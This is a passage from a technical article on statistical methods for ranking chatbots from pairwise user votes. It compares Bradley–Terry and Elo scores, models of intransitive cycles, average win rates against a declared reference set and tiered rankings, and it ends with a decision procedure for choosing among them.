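Separate rankings are not always more relevant than an overall one. Compar:IA's raw ranking, which comes entirely from French votes, has a rank correlation of 0.79 with Arena's overall ranking and 0.78 with Arena's French one. The first figure covers 49 models and the second 40, and Arena's French scores are based on fewer votes than its overall scores. Still, these correlations give no reason to think that a French user would learn much more from Arena's French ranking than from its overall one.

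### Cycles

The vector scores described earlier give chatbot i a pair of numbers (u_i, v_i) and set the log-odds that i beats j to u_i v_j − u_j v_i. If every v is 1, this is u_i − u_j, which is the BTL model. In general, each chatbot is a point in a plane, and the log-odds depend on the two points' distances from the origin and the angle between them. Three chatbots spaced evenly around a circle centered on the origin form a rock-paper-scissors cycle, and each beats the next 60% of the time if the squared radius is 0.47.

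Using more pairs of numbers per chatbot can represent more complicated patterns. However, as Tang and colleagues point out, the loss for vector scores is not convex, so step-by-step fitting may end at scores that are not the best.

Lee and Chen (2025), in *Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic Transitivity*, avoid that problem by estimating the whole table of log-odds at once and limiting the sum of its singular values, which measure the strength of its separate patterns. This makes the fitting problem convex, so the method can find the best solution. They also prove that, up to a constant factor, no other method can achieve a smaller worst-case error.

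Their two real data sets gave opposite results. On professional matches of the video game StarCraft II, with 1,958 players, their model correctly predicted 76.6% of held-out results and BTL 71.3%. On tennis, with 723 players, BTL did slightly better, at 65.8% against 65.2%. Even the StarCraft result may not hold generally. When Tang and colleagues predicted each game from earlier games only, Elo beat vector scores, with a log loss of 0.571 against 0.583. The two studies used different data and fitting methods, so it's hard to know which difference explains the conflicting results. On arena votes, as described earlier, flexible models have brought almost no gain.

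Lee and Chen estimate that 70% of trios in StarCraft break transitivity. Their definition is close to strong transitivity, so the 70% can include trios with a consistent order, like A, B and C in the running example, as well as cycles. The figure also does not account for errors in the estimated win rates.

If there are cycles, there may be no overall order to report. In *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley–Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory*, Okahara, Nakagawa and Sugasawa (2026) offer a way to report whatever order remains. Like Singh and Davidov, they split the log-odds into a score part and a cyclic part, and they add an optional term for known features of each pair. Because the cyclic part has many dimensions, they use a prior distribution that pulls each of its components towards zero unless the votes strongly support it.

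Ranking chatbots by the score part alone can again let copies of C put B ahead of A. When every pair counts equally, a chatbot's score in this part is its average log-odds of winning against the whole field, which includes the copies.

Okahara and colleagues propose two summaries that avoid this. The first, a blockwise ranking, divides the competitors into ordered blocks so that every member of a higher block beats every member of a lower one with high posterior probability. It leaves the order within each block unspecified. They prove that exactly one such ranking has the largest possible number of blocks. The second, a dominance graph, has an arrow for every pair whose winner is clear, so it can show cycles.

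Suppose X beats Y, Y beats Z, Z beats X, and all three beat W. The blockwise ranking puts X, Y and Z in the top block and W below them. If W beats Z instead, all four fall into a single block, and only the graph distinguishes them. New competitors can also merge blocks by creating cycles, but they can't reverse the order of two existing competitors as long as the estimated direct win rates stay the same. In the running example, with enough votes, the blocks are A, then B, then C, however many copies of C take part.

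Okahara and colleagues applied the method to dominance contests among animals. No one has published a test of it on chatbot votes, and their model leaves out ties. For pairs that have never been compared directly, the result is extrapolated from the model.

### Average win rates against fixed opponents

The Borda score avoids a score model altogether, but it changes when the field changes. The solution is to fix the field. The analyst declares a reference set S of opponents and publishes, for each chatbot i,

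r_i = (1/|S|) Σ_(j in S) p_ij,

where |S| is the number of opponents in the set and a chatbot's win rate against itself counts as one half. Lee and Chen define the same quantity for use when there is no overall ranking. It is the probability that chatbot i beats an opponent picked at random from S.

With A, B and C as the reference set, A scores 58.3%, B 53.3% and C 38.3%. Adding five copies of C to the site doesn't change these scores, because the copies are not in the reference set. Changing the set can change the ranking, however. If C were the only reference opponent, B would lead A by 70% to 65%. The site's operators therefore need to justify their choice of set publicly. A reasonable set would have one model per company, so that no company's style dominates, and each model's weights would be fixed, so that no opponent changes unnoticed.

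An average win rate is no less precise than a BTL score. With 20 opponents of similar strength and 200 votes against each, its 95% interval is about 1.5 percentage points either way. This corresponds to 11 Elo points, the same as for a BTL score from 4,000 such votes. The main drawback is that every chatbot needs votes against every reference opponent, whereas BTL can estimate win rates for pairs without votes.

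The set also becomes less useful as chatbots improve. Once new chatbots beat the reference opponents 95% of the time, it takes about five times as many votes to detect the same small Elo difference between two of the new chatbots. The site must then choose a new set, and it should publish results against both sets for a while so that readers can relate the old results to the new ones.

A full table of win rates keeps details that any summary loses, but its entries are noisy. A win rate from 200 votes has a 95% interval of about ±7 points. If the BTL predictions are off by 1.9 points on a typical pair, as in the arena votes, the recorded rate is more accurate than the prediction only for pairs with more than about 700 votes. A weighted average of the two is more accurate than either. For a pair with N votes, it gives the recorded rate a weight of N/(N + 700) and the BTL prediction the rest.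 At 90 votes per pair, roughly the average in the 2025 release, the recorded rate gets a weight of 11%. A site should publish this average next to the raw rate and the number of votes, so that readers can see how much of each figure comes from the BTL model.

### Tiers of nine

Makur and Singh's suggestion of tiers of about nine models has little support, because their test is more sensitive on larger sets. By their theory, with the same number of votes per pair, a test on 21 chatbots can detect a misfit about a third smaller than a test on nine can.

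Fitting BTL separately within each tier would also discard most of the votes. If a hundred chatbots meet each other equally often, a chatbot in a tier of nine keeps only 8% of its votes. For a chatbot with 10,000 votes, the standard error rises from 3.5 Elo points to about 12. In the November ranking, nine neighbouring chatbots near the top span roughly 15 points, so the order within a tier would be mostly noise. Readers would still need a way to compare chatbots in different tiers.

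Tiers make more sense for presenting a ranking than for fitting one. Their boundaries should then come from the evidence, as in a blockwise ranking, and their sizes will vary. Stoica and colleagues instead used a clustering algorithm to group 100 chatbots. It placed two in the top tier and the other 98 in a second, which it divided further. But the distances it used came from their largest model, which did poorly on held-out data, and a clustering algorithm produces groups even when skill varies smoothly.

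### The case for keeping one score

A false model with few parameters can predict better than a truer one with many. Tang and colleagues showed this in simulations where the win rates satisfied strong or weak transitivity but not BTL. They simulated 100,000 games, first among 1,000 players and then among 100. With 1,000 players, each played about 200 games, and Elo predicted results better than vector scores or a table of pairwise rates. With 100 players, each played about 2,000 games, and the systems with more parameters could predict better than Elo. When they also let players' strengths change and paired players by rating, Elo still predicted reasonably well with 1,000 players, but the predictions from vector scores became much worse.

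The same held for ranking. Systems that predicted results well also tended to put each pair of players in the right order.

Their explanation treats Elo as a learning procedure instead of an estimate of fixed skills. After each game, Elo changes the two scores by

w_i ← w_i + η(o − p) and w_j ← w_j − η(o − p),

where o is 1 if i won and 0 if it lost, p is the predicted probability that i wins, and η is here the step size. A favourite with a 60% chance gains 0.4η by winning and drops 0.6η by losing. This update is exactly one step of gradient descent on the log loss of that game.

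The total log loss then has two components. The first is the loss of the best fixed scores chosen in hindsight, which is high if BTL fits badly. The second is the regret, the extra loss from having to learn the scores along the way. A standard theorem bounds Elo's average regret per game by a constant times √(N/T) for N players and T games, if the step size shrinks at a suitable rate. The theorem does not require BTL to be true or the players' skills to be constant. Richer systems can reduce the first component, but they usually have more regret because they have more to learn.

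The theorem helps explain the pattern, but its bound is too loose to explain the size of the differences between rating systems. With the constants that Tang and colleagues use, the bound for their arena data is about 0.2 per vote, while the actual differences are around 0.001. The theorem also compares Elo only with fixed scores, so it guarantees little about Elo's performance if no fixed scores fit well.

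Having many models and few votes is a good reason to keep one score per model in a small evaluation. On the main arena, where each chatbot in Tang and colleagues' data had about 23,000 votes, one score does well because the misfit is small, not because the data are sparse. Neither reason favors Elo's game-by-game updates over a BTL fit to all the votes, which has equally few parameters and does not depend on the order of the votes.

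### A decision procedure

1. Decide what the reader wants to know. Someone choosing between two chatbots needs their direct win rate. Someone who wants a good all-round chatbot needs an average against a declared field, and a programmer needs the ranking for programming. If the reader wants to discount presentation, the ranking should adjust for style even if BTL fits perfectly.
2. Estimate the size of the misfit and compare it with the gaps that matter. A misfit of two percentage points is harmless between chatbots 100 Elo points apart but can reverse two that are three points apart.
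3. Look for the source, starting with draws, presentation order, related models, groups of questions and dates. These need few extra parameters, so the analyst should rule them out before turning to models of cycles.
4. Compare log loss on held-out votes, and separately on held-out pairs. A richer model may predict familiar pairs better and new ones worse. The test set must be large. Even a model that knew every true win rate would need about 11,000 held-out votes for a misfit of 1.9 points to produce a gain of two standard errors.
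5. Rank the chatbots by BTL scores, by average win rate against the declared field and by direct majorities. Simulated votes from the fitted BTL model show how many disagreements to expect by chance.
6. If the richer model does not predict better and the orders agree, keep the single scores and publish the size of the misfit with them. If the orders disagree by more than chance, publish the average win rates and list the pairs in dispute with their direct results. Switch to a richer model only if it predicts better on held-out data and the improvement matters to the reader.

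In the running example, suppose each pair has 10,000 votes. The misfit is large, about five percentage points, and a model with a cyclic part would predict better. Yet BTL scores, average win rates and direct majorities all rank A first, B second and C third, so the simple ranking is safe for someone choosing between A and B. It would mislead a company that wants to replace C with the chatbot that users most often prefer to C. That company should choose B, and of these summaries, only the table of pairwise win rates shows this.
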